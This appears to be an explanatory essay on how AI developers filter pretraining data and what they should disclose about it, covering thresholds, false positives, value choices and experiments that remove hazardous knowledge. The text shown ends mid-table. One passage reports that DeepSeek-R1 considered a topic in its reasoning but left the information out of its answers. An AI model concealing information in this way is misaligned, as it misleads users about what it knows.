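# What AI Developers Should Disclose About Filtering Their Training Data

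## How training data is filtered and where developers report it

Training data filtering is the practice of removing, down-weighting or rewriting material before an AI model learns from it. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in an enormous collection of text. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) describes scrapes of the public web as the base of most such collections, with books, scientific papers, legal documents and computer code mixed in. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Nobody could read that much text, so developers use filters, which are software steps that remove, down-weight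 or rewrite data according to a rule or a score.

Developers often report how they filter training data in a sentence or two. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data as "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information", and gives no further detail on filtering. Downstream users, the people and organisations that build on, buy or rely on a model someone else trained, can seldom inspect the data. The more procedures such a sentence could truthfully describe, the more badly it could mislead them.

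### From a category to a deletion

A developer first has to define what the filter should find. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic. Topical pages, such as news reports on riots or clinical guides to eating disorders, discuss a harm, while Toxic pages promote it. In the web collections the paper examined, 2.1 to 4.1% of pages were Toxic and another 3.4 to 10.6% were Topical. Two developers could both say they filter "self-harm content" when one removes only pages that promote self-harm and the other removes every page on the subject, including suicide-prevention pages.

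The simplest detector is a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses whose presence triggers removal. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model for phones, describes a pipeline that uses both kinds. It excludes addresses on UT1, a list of sites in categories such as adult content, malware and fake news. It also drops any text in which profane words exceed a ratio of 0.005, or one word in 200, so that a single swear word does not remove a whole document. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) also uses UT1 and rejects every page from a listed site before any software examines the page's content.

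Classifiers are more flexible. A classifier is a model trained on examples labelled by people or other models to score how well each piece of text fits a category. Developers can also use one to score how closely text resembles a reference set. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a classifier trained with Wikipedia entries as good text and spam emails as bad.

Many pipelines run several detectors in sequence, starting with those that use the least compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline designed to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. A language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers on the subject to create a blocklist of 6,178 entries. The pipeline sent documents containing two or more of these terms to a classifier and kept the rest, more than 90% of documents, without further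 review.

The threshold is the classifier score above which a filter removes text. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in a late training stage rich in scientific text. At 0.5, the same classifier removed about 2%. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses a threshold of 0.939. Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, so the higher threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic's filter is more lenient. Readers can therefore learn more from the share of text removed than from the threshold, which is almost meaningless on its own.

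Developers must also choose whether to filter by token, sentence, document or entire site. *Deep Ignorance* ran its classifier on long documents in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk crossed the threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A phrase like "insert the catheter" could be removed while the sentences around it stayed. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's understanding of related biology less than deleting whole documents did.

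Finally, developers must decide what to do with the flagged text. Rathi and Radford tried two alternatives to dropping it. In one, the model still received the medical tokens as context but got no training signal from them; in the other, a placeholder replaced them. Some filters edit pages instead of rejecting them. One step in the *FLUX* pipeline strips web addresses out of running text. It removed 1.13% of the text, more than four times what the site blocklist removed, but a count of rejected documents would not include this text. Down-weighting is even less visible. Longpre and colleagues note that developers commonly raise the share of sources such as Wikipedia and books in the training mix, which lowers the share of everything else.

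### Harm filters, quality filters and later safeguards

A harm filter has the stated purpose of removing harmful, unsafe or illegal content. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference set. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "safety filtering" and "quality filtering" as separate techniques, and names pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material among the content the company filters.

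In practice, filtering for quality and filtering for safety overlap. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) scores every document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any that falls short on even one. This cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Readers can't tell from those totals how many of the 11 billion removed documents failed on safety and how many failed only on quality. A filter that its developer describes purely in terms of quality can also remove some groups' writing more often than others', an effect that researchers have measured.

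Filtering also differs from the safeguards developers add after pretraining. Safety training teaches a pretrained model to respond differently, for instance by refusing to help with a weapon. Guardrails are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. Neither removes knowledge from the underlying model, so Rathi and Radford consider both easier to get around than filtering.

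Vendors' vocabulary makes it easy to confuse screening training data with screening live traffic. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, points out that similar classifiers can be used for both, with a small, fast one on live traffic and a larger, slower one "offline", on training data. A buyer who reads only that a company "uses safety classifiers" therefore cannot know whether those classifiers filtered the model's training data or only screen its live traffic.

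In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable 5, the version for general access, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anything Anthropic filtered out of the training data is missing from both. A company can quickly loosen safeguards for a trusted customer, but it has to train the model further to restore knowledge that was filtered out.

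### Why most of what a filter removes may be harmless

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, of which 1%, or 10 million, are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter then removes 9 million harmful documents and 49.5 million of the 990 million harmless ones. About 85% of the 58.5 million documents removed are therefore false positives, meaning documents the filter removes even though they do not belong to the category it targets.

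This happens because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Even if the filter catches most of the harmful documents, a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than correct detections. Moving the threshold changes the proportion of each. The table shows two other settings for the same imaginary collection, using invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold (hypothetical) | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmless share of removals | Harmful left in |
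|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 9.8 million | 148.5 million | 94% | 0.2 million |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 9 million | 49.5 million | 85% | 1 million |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 7 million | 4.95 million | 41% | 3 million |

No single setting here is correct. A developer worried about nerve agents might accept the top row, because even one recipe left in the data could matter. The bottom row looks more sensible for crude jokes. Developers have to weigh the harm that remains against the text that is lost, and those with the same stated aim could reasonably disagree. When they disagree because they weigh harms, groups or viewpoints differently, the decision is a value choice.

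Engineers describe the trade-off with recall, the share of the target that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged text that belongs to the target. In the middle row, recall is 90% and precision is about 15%. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, used alone, had 98% recall on the team's two test sets, with precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. Those precision figures do not transfer directly to the open web. Target documents made up more than a third of each test set and are far scarcer online, which would lower precision. But many of the harmless test documents were biology papers, and ordinary web pages are much easier to tell apart from virology, which would raise it.

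Test scores can also mislead developers. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting weapons-related text. A large language model prompted with a written policy did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But when they added it to their pipeline as a second check, the combined filter did not reduce the trained model's weapons knowledge. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

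Most of the false positives that Mendu and colleagues found were pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. Their classifier did well on sexual content, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88, and poorly on hate and violence, at 0.59 and 0.44. A single accuracy figure for "harmful content" would hide that gap and the fact that much of the wrongly flagged text is likely to be journalism.

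### What "we removed harmful content" leaves open

*Deep Ignorance* offers a real case of one description covering very different filters. O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of the same model, all with the aim of removing the same biological knowledge. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. With the classifier as a second check and the threshold at 0.5, the figure was 0.94%. "We filtered out dual-use biology" would be true of both versions, although one lost nine times as many documents as the other. They published the figures, so a reader can tell the versions apart. Someone who has only the sentence "we removed harmful content" would still have to ask:

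- Which harms, and does a page that discusses a harm count along with one that promotes it?
- What did the detecting, and who or what labelled the examples it learned from?
- Where did the developer set the threshold, and what share of the text went as a result?
- Did the filter act on words, documents or whole sites, and did it delete the text or alter it?
- How much of the removed text was harmless, and what kind of text was it?
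- Did the filter work equally well in every language and for every harm?
- Did it cover all of the training data or only one stage?

Some published descriptions of filtering leave even the category of filtered content unclear. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but doesn't name what the classifiers looked for. For its earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it used safety classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content", and gave one example, sexual material involving a minor. Few people would dispute filtering that material, but they might dispute whatever else the phrase covers.

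### The documents and their readers

Statements like these appear in model documentation. Model cards are short. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page calls them "simple, structured overviews" of how a model was designed and evaluated. System cards, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish, are longer and focus on safety tests and safeguards, so only a small part covers training data. Technical reports are research papers on how a team built a model or dataset, and they can be far more exact. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) has a table showing each filter's threshold and how much it removed. The web-address filter, for example, removed 7.17% of tokens, and the language filter removed 4.00%. The law also requires some summaries, such as the one OpenAI filed for GPT-6 Astra under the European Union's AI Act.

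Readers may have to go from one document to another to find out how training data was filtered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* contains no account of data processing and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card does the same with the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Downstream users need different things from these documents. Fine-tuners train a model's weights further on their own data. A hospital group adapting a model for infectious-disease work would want to know whether a biosecurity filter had removed virology, because its own records may not cover the missing material. Application builders usually reach a model through the developer's servers and cannot change the weights, but they can add guardrails, or supply missing facts in the prompt if they know which facts are missing. Procurement officers, who choose models for a company or a public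 body, may have little besides the documents to compare. If two cards both list "safety filtering" without further detail, the officers have no basis for preferring either model.

Researchers, who read model documentation to explain a model's behaviour or check on its developer, have criticised it most openly. Longpre and colleagues call data documentation "often terse, performative". AIAL, a research group in Ireland that grades the legally required summaries, gave Google's summary for Gemma 4 a C, mainly because it was high-level where the official template calls for detail.

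## When a filter embodies a value choice

A filter embodies a value choice when it reflects how its developer weighs harms, groups or viewpoints. Two developers who both set out to remove hate speech may weigh these differently and so delete different text. They can also delete different text for reasons unrelated to their values, such as one developer having less data to spare or a bug in its software.

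We can test whether a filtering decision meets this definition by imagining two reasonable developers with the same stated aim, raw data, budget and measurements of what each possible filter would remove. If they might still remove different text, the decision is a value choice. The budget and measurements must be the same because more money or better evidence would settle many disagreements, which therefore aren't about values.

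### Engineering settings and errors

Some filtering decisions fall outside the definition. C4, a web dataset used to train Google's T5 models, leaves out pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin used to fill page layouts. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) classes this among the relatively straightforward filters, and a developer is unlikely to have an ethical or political reason to keep such pages. The amount of text removed is a poor guide to whether a filter embodies a value choice. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open training collection of three trillion tokens whose builders removed 53.2% of their web documents only because the web addresses were duplicates. That was an engineering setting, a decision based on cost, quantity or measured performance.

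Dolma's filters for hate and sexual content are a harder case. Its builders trained a classifier for each and ran both on every sentence they had taken from the web. The filters removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4 and 29.1 to 34.9% at 0.0004. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better, but the builders chose 0.4 because the stricter setting would have left them with too few tokens. They planned to start with more web data next time and filter more strictly.

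They chose the threshold for an engineering reason, and more data would have changed the decision. But a developer with data to spare would face the same two settings and have to decide whether removing even slightly toxic sentences is worth losing a third of the text, which is a value choice. A reader who has only the number cannot tell whether the developer chose it for engineering reasons or as a value choice.

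Developers can also disagree about facts. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented multilingual model, exempts two collections of educational web pages from its toxicity filter, on the ground that selecting for educational content had already filtered them. Somebody could check this claim by counting the toxic pages in those collections.

A removal is an error, rather than a value choice, when the developer would agree on reading the text that it should have stayed. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found such errors in the programs that developers use to pick out English pages. These programs sometimes give low scores to English text that is full of product names, or of names of people and places outside the English-speaking world. Other low-scoring pages mixed English with Chinese, Spanish or Polish, and the developer has to decide whether those belong in an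 "English" collection. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, but that figure includes both the mistakes and the mixed-language pages.

A filter's errors can become value choices once the developer knows about them. If a team measures how many medical pages its filter deletes by mistake and uses the filter anyway, it has decided that the loss is acceptable, and another team could decide otherwise.

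### Seven filters on the same web pages

If value choices were rare, filters with the same purpose should remove much the same text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters whose developers have published descriptions of them. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used software to find people's names and match them to Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, to identify each person's gender and origin. Each sample yielded about 128,000 mentions, two-thirds of them of Western men. The researchers' "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

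The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter would remove.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (mostly sexual terms) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list (mostly racist and misogynist terms) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
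| FastText (toxicity classifier used for Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters removed a larger share of mentions for one of the two groups of women than for any other group, but the size of the gap varies a great deal. The profanity-check filter removed mentions of Western women at about four times the rate for Western men. For Perspective, the difference is only 0.02 percentage points, or around four mentions in a sample.

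Part of the gap follows from the filters' purpose. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it isn't among the five most common occupations for Western women in the unfiltered samples. A developer who set out to remove pornography would expect that, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad. Their method counts only people with a Wikipedia page, so the rates may not hold for anyone else.

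The classifiers differed more over which sentences to remove than over how many. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Two developers could each have written "we used a classifier to remove toxic content" and removed largely different text. Some of this mismatch must be error, since neither classifier is very accurate. Some comes from thresholds, because the researchers set a cut-off of 0.8 for profanity-check but used FastText's own labels unchanged. It is unclear from the 35.8% figure how much of the mismatch, if any, comes from a real difference over what counts as toxic.

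The most frequent matches from the Shutterstock word list all concerned sex or nudity, while those from the HateBase list included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes". Anyone who picks one list over the other is deciding whether it is more important to remove sexual language or language about race and sexuality, and better measurement would not settle that choice. HateBase's five most frequent matches also included "married to", which looks like an error.

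The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. They were poor substitutes for a harm filter. The one modelled on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences the harm filters had flagged. Apertus relied on a different kind of quality filter, for educational content, but the result is a good reason to check the assumption behind its exemption.

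### What two annotators would have kept

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared automated filtering with the judgments of two linguistics undergraduates. The researchers ran four harm filters and three guardrails over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The students read 500 of these sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

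The 88.5% can't be used as an error rate for filters on the open web, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful ones. Two students also can't represent the public. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but two people who both want to keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.46, which researchers usually call moderate.

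The students' written reasons are more useful than the headline figure. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because deletion would make sex workers invisible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services. On politics, they wanted to keep 54 sentences as political viewpoints and remove 17 as politically slanted. A more accurate classifier would not settle differences like these, because the students were weighing two real harms against each other.

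The audit's figures for particular groups are easy to misread because the researchers computed them only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among those sentences, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the ones mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of the ones mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates show which filters account for a group's removals, but they don't show how much of the text about that group is removed. For example, if 1,000 sentences mention a group and the filters flag ten of them, nine because of the Shutterstock list, the list's rate would be 90%, although it would remove only 0.9% of the sentences about that group.

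The most extreme figure is for Central America. Of the already flagged sentences that mention the region, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, and Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues don't explain why. But the Dolma toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences and HateBase 0.2%, so the text seems to contain a lot of sexual vocabulary but little abuse.

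The 99.3% rate for Central Americans could come from a batch of adult advertisements or video titles labelled by nationality. The audit uses United Nations regions, which place Mexico in Central America, so "Mexican" would count. The same explanation would fit Eastern Asia, where the Shutterstock list flagged 82.2%. A few websites repeating a phrase could produce hundreds of such sentences, but the audit's margins of error are calculated as if every sentence were independent. Until somebody counts how many websites the sentences came from, the 99.3% is weak evidence that filters are deleting ordinary writing about Central Americans.

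### Borrowed lists and reference sets

Developers often inherit value choices from people who were solving a different problem. The Shutterstock list was made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as users typed. C4's builders used it to delete every page that contained any word on it. UT1, the website blocklist used in the *FLUX* pipeline and in the one for the German phone model, has a similar history. Schools usually use it to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which applied it to training data. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries and includes some social networks because their users may post adult material. That caution is reasonable for a school, but a developer who borrows the list applies it to a model that adults will use.

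Dodge and colleagues found that the word list used to filter C4 removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or roughly 8%. Those documents contained 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

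Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the exceptions included pages about same-sex marriage.

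They also found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets labeled the documents by dialect. It might have treated swearing itself as a sign of dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

The deleted medical pages look like errors, but the decision to use a word list at all was a value choice, and some reasonable people would have decided otherwise. Dodge and colleagues, who also care about offensive text, recommend against any use of blocklists to filter web data.

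A quality filter inherits preferences from its reference set. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a newspaper's average score, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained about 14% of the variation in scores.

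Subject matter affected scores more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues call the preference for wealthy, urban areas an unintended consequence, and there is no reason to doubt it, but deciding what good writing looks like was still a value choice. Lucy and colleagues showed how much that choice matters by scoring pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. A filter trained on pages linked from Reddit favoured news and software, while one trained on Wikipedia favoured research, film and music. Home inspectors' pages scored poorly under several filters, and under two of them, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages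 would have removed about a third of the home inspectors' pages. The filters generally scored individuals' pages higher than those of organisations, and a country's wealth made no significant difference, which critics might not expect.

### DeepSeek-V2 and "contentious content"

In 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had filtered "contentious content" shaped by regional cultures out of the training data for its model DeepSeek-V2. Most filtering statements name a harm, but DeepSeek removed this content because people disagree about it. DeepSeek was unusually frank that its filter involved values, but its statement is very hard to interpret. Defending private gun ownership or criticising a ruling party is contentious in some countries and unremarkable in others. Developers in China and Texas could both apply DeepSeek's rule in good faith and remove different pages. Each would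 also be likely to overlook views so common locally that nobody there thinks of them as contentious.

The behaviour of DeepSeek's later models doesn't reveal what the statement left out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on the 99 topics, including the Hong Kong protests, where it most often suppressed information. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. The model therefore left information out after it had begun working on the subject, so an answer that avoids a topic doesn't prove that a filter removed the topic from the training data.

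R1's answers still reflected regional values. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that when researchers asked in English how to take blessings from elders, the model described the customs of several cultures, and when they asked in Chinese, it followed Chinese norms. The researchers asked only a handful of handwritten questions, and R1 is a later model, so the results don't show whether the DeepSeek-V2 filter worked or whose idea of "contentious" it applied.

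### Four test cases

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers have found illegal material in widely used training sets. If the material is sexual imagery of children, no reasonable developer would weigh the harms and decide to keep it, and possessing it is a crime in most countries. Removing it therefore strongly expresses a value but is not a value choice. Developers could well disagree, however, about whether a filter should also delete text about child sexual abuse, such as survivors' memoirs, court reports and advice to parents.

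Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle. Dodge and colleagues cite evidence that people find a reclaimed racial slur less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. If a developer aims to remove hate speech, every friendly use that the filter deletes is an error by the developer's own standard. But a word list doesn't show who is speaking, so a developer who relies on one must either lose the friendly uses or keep the hostile ones. In the 2026 audit, automated systems flagged a film reviewer's praise for a lesbian character, apparently because the reviewer had used a reclaimed word for her. The students would have kept the sentence. Each such loss is a mistake, but deciding how many to accept for each piece of abuse removed is a value choice.

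Whether a filter removes sex education depends on how the developer understands the filter's aim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes "filtering not safe for work (NSFW) content from the corpus" and doesn't define the term at that point. A page showing how to put on a condom would be out of place on many office screens, but a health service building a chatbot for teenagers would want the model to have learned from it. One developer who filters NSFW content could keep that page and another could delete it. Dolma's builders used the same label, but they named the public set of comments they trained their classifier on, so a reader can at least look up what the label meant in practice.

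Developers could agree on the clearest cases of political extremism, such as a terrorist group's recruitment material, but disagree about whether to keep a manifesto that historians study or the programme of a banned separatist party. One sentence tested in the 2026 audit accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners in a drive for votes. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. One student objected that removing it would mean "loss of some political points of view".

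The companies that make guardrails have different priorities too. When Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified sentences that no filter had flagged, 22.8% of its unsafe verdicts were for political sensitivity. That category was not among the three most common for Llama Guard, whose unsafe verdicts were mostly for intellectual property and privacy problems. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy. A developer who used it to filter training data would have to decide what to do with text that gets that label.

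### If all selection involves values

A sceptic might object that the definition doesn't separate value choices from other filtering decisions. Gururangan and colleagues argue that some selection is inevitable, and that nobody can assemble a body of text without adopting some view of which language is worth having. If every filter expresses values, any duty to explain value choices would extend to every formatting rule.

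The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A decision can express a value even if reasonable developers couldn't disagree about it on grounds of value, and the definition concerns only the disagreement. That is why it leaves out the removal of child abuse imagery, duplicate pages and misread English. The definition also matches what readers can work out on their own. If a developer says it removed duplicates, they can predict fairly well what was removed, but if it says it removed toxic content, they have to guess which classifier it used, and different classifiers flag largely different sentences.

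Much depends here on what counts as "reasonable." A developer could insist that anyone who would have kept the deleted text is unreasonable. That is hard to defend once other competent developers, or researchers who share the aim, have publicly decided otherwise, as happened with blocklists. But there is no such public disagreement to cite when nobody outside the company knows about the decision.

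Some formatting rules are also borderline. C4's filter drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes menus and button labels but also a good deal of verse and casual writing. If the only loss were poetry, this would be a matter of taste and fall outside the definition. But the rule starts to look like a value choice if the people who write without full stops belong disproportionately to particular age groups or communities. A developer would have to measure whose lines the rule removes to know whether they do.

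## What filtering changes for the people who use the model

Filtering matters to downstream users mainly if it changes how the model behaves. The most direct way to find out is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and give both the same tests. Training a model twice is expensive, so most published comparisons use small models.

### Models trained without a subject

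Anthropic's August 2025 experiment on weapons-related text shows how much depends on the way a developer reports an effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and added documents from a larger pool to the filtered set so that both models learned from the same number. On WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. A developer could report this as a drop of 2.9 percentage points or as a one-third reduction in the score above guessing.

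They report this as a 33% relative reduction, because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. The arithmetic is right, but a buyer who saw only "33%" would probably imagine a larger drop than 29 correct answers per thousand. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. When the team filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of data they removed, so another developer can't work out how much text they had to remove to get the 2.9-point drop.

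The *Deep Ignorance* experiment is far better documented. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter, the blocklist used alone, removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a late stage. To make up the difference, the researchers trained the filtered models on a little of the remaining text more than once.

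A model can beat chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

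The finding that filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities doesn't cover virology. The general-knowledge test includes a virology section, but O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their measures of harmless knowledge because it overlaps with the hazardous questions. That makes sense in a study of bioweapons, but a hospital that treats infectious diseases would care about virology more than almost anything else on the test.

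Rathi and Radford give a better idea of what an ordinary user would notice, because they had their models answer everyday health questions. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical text. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Filtering by token slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine.

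A language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. In the printed examples, the models appear to make claims rather than admit ignorance. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Another listed cancer and heart disease among the conditions that dry lips can indicate. Most people would recognise the claim about bone cysts as nonsense, but the one about dry lips sounds like ordinary health advice.

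In a separate series of models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. Stricter filtering removed more medical ability but also weakened the models in other areas. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model with about one 7,000th of the computing power, and that of their largest document-filtered model with about one 30th. Both gaps widened as the models grew, which suggests that filtering might have a larger effect in larger models, at least up to the sizes they tried.

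### A filter that left most of the skill in place

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a comparison at a much larger scale. Its Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. While developing the next version, K3.1 Pro, the company found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

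Moonshot's filtering had a modest effect on its model's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3, which solved 33.3%. Someone told only that Moonshot "removed cyberattack-related material" could easily expect a model that is bad at hacking.

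The filter met Moonshot's own standard. When the company announced K3.1 Pro, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and it wanted to avoid exceeding what freely available models could already do. DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the same test, and the released version of K3.1 Pro does not beat that score, though the unfiltered version would have. Another company with the same data might have aimed for a score near K3's and filtered out much more.

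At least two things could explain why so much of the skill remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned in pretraining. General coding also probably teaches much of what an attacker needs, since people who find and fix flaws have to understand them. Moonshot's figures don't separate these explanations. Maier notes that the announcement has no information on the training data, which also leaves the size of the cuts unknown.

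The cuts could also affect people who defend software. Mendu and colleagues classify tutorials on ethical hacking as Topical, not Toxic. A security team that uses K3.1 Pro to audit old code would want to know whether Moonshot removed such tutorials.

### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model worse at spotting toxic text, which many companies want models to do. In an early large comparison, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets. They made the less toxic versions by removing documents that the Perspective classifier scored above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 down to 0.3.

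Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering toxic text out of training data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying toxicity and at generalising to other tasks. A newspaper that wants a model to moderate its readers' comments would be better off with one trained on some abusive text.

Li and colleagues then asked whether a developer should leave toxic text in the training data and deal with the toxicity afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum with almost no rules about abuse. They increased 4chan's share of the training data in steps from 0 to 25%. Adding more 4chan posts made the model steadily better at detecting toxicity, but also more toxic before detoxification. A moderate amount slightly improved its general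 knowledge.

The results changed once they applied the kinds of treatment developers use after pretraining. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the models continued prompts from a test about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
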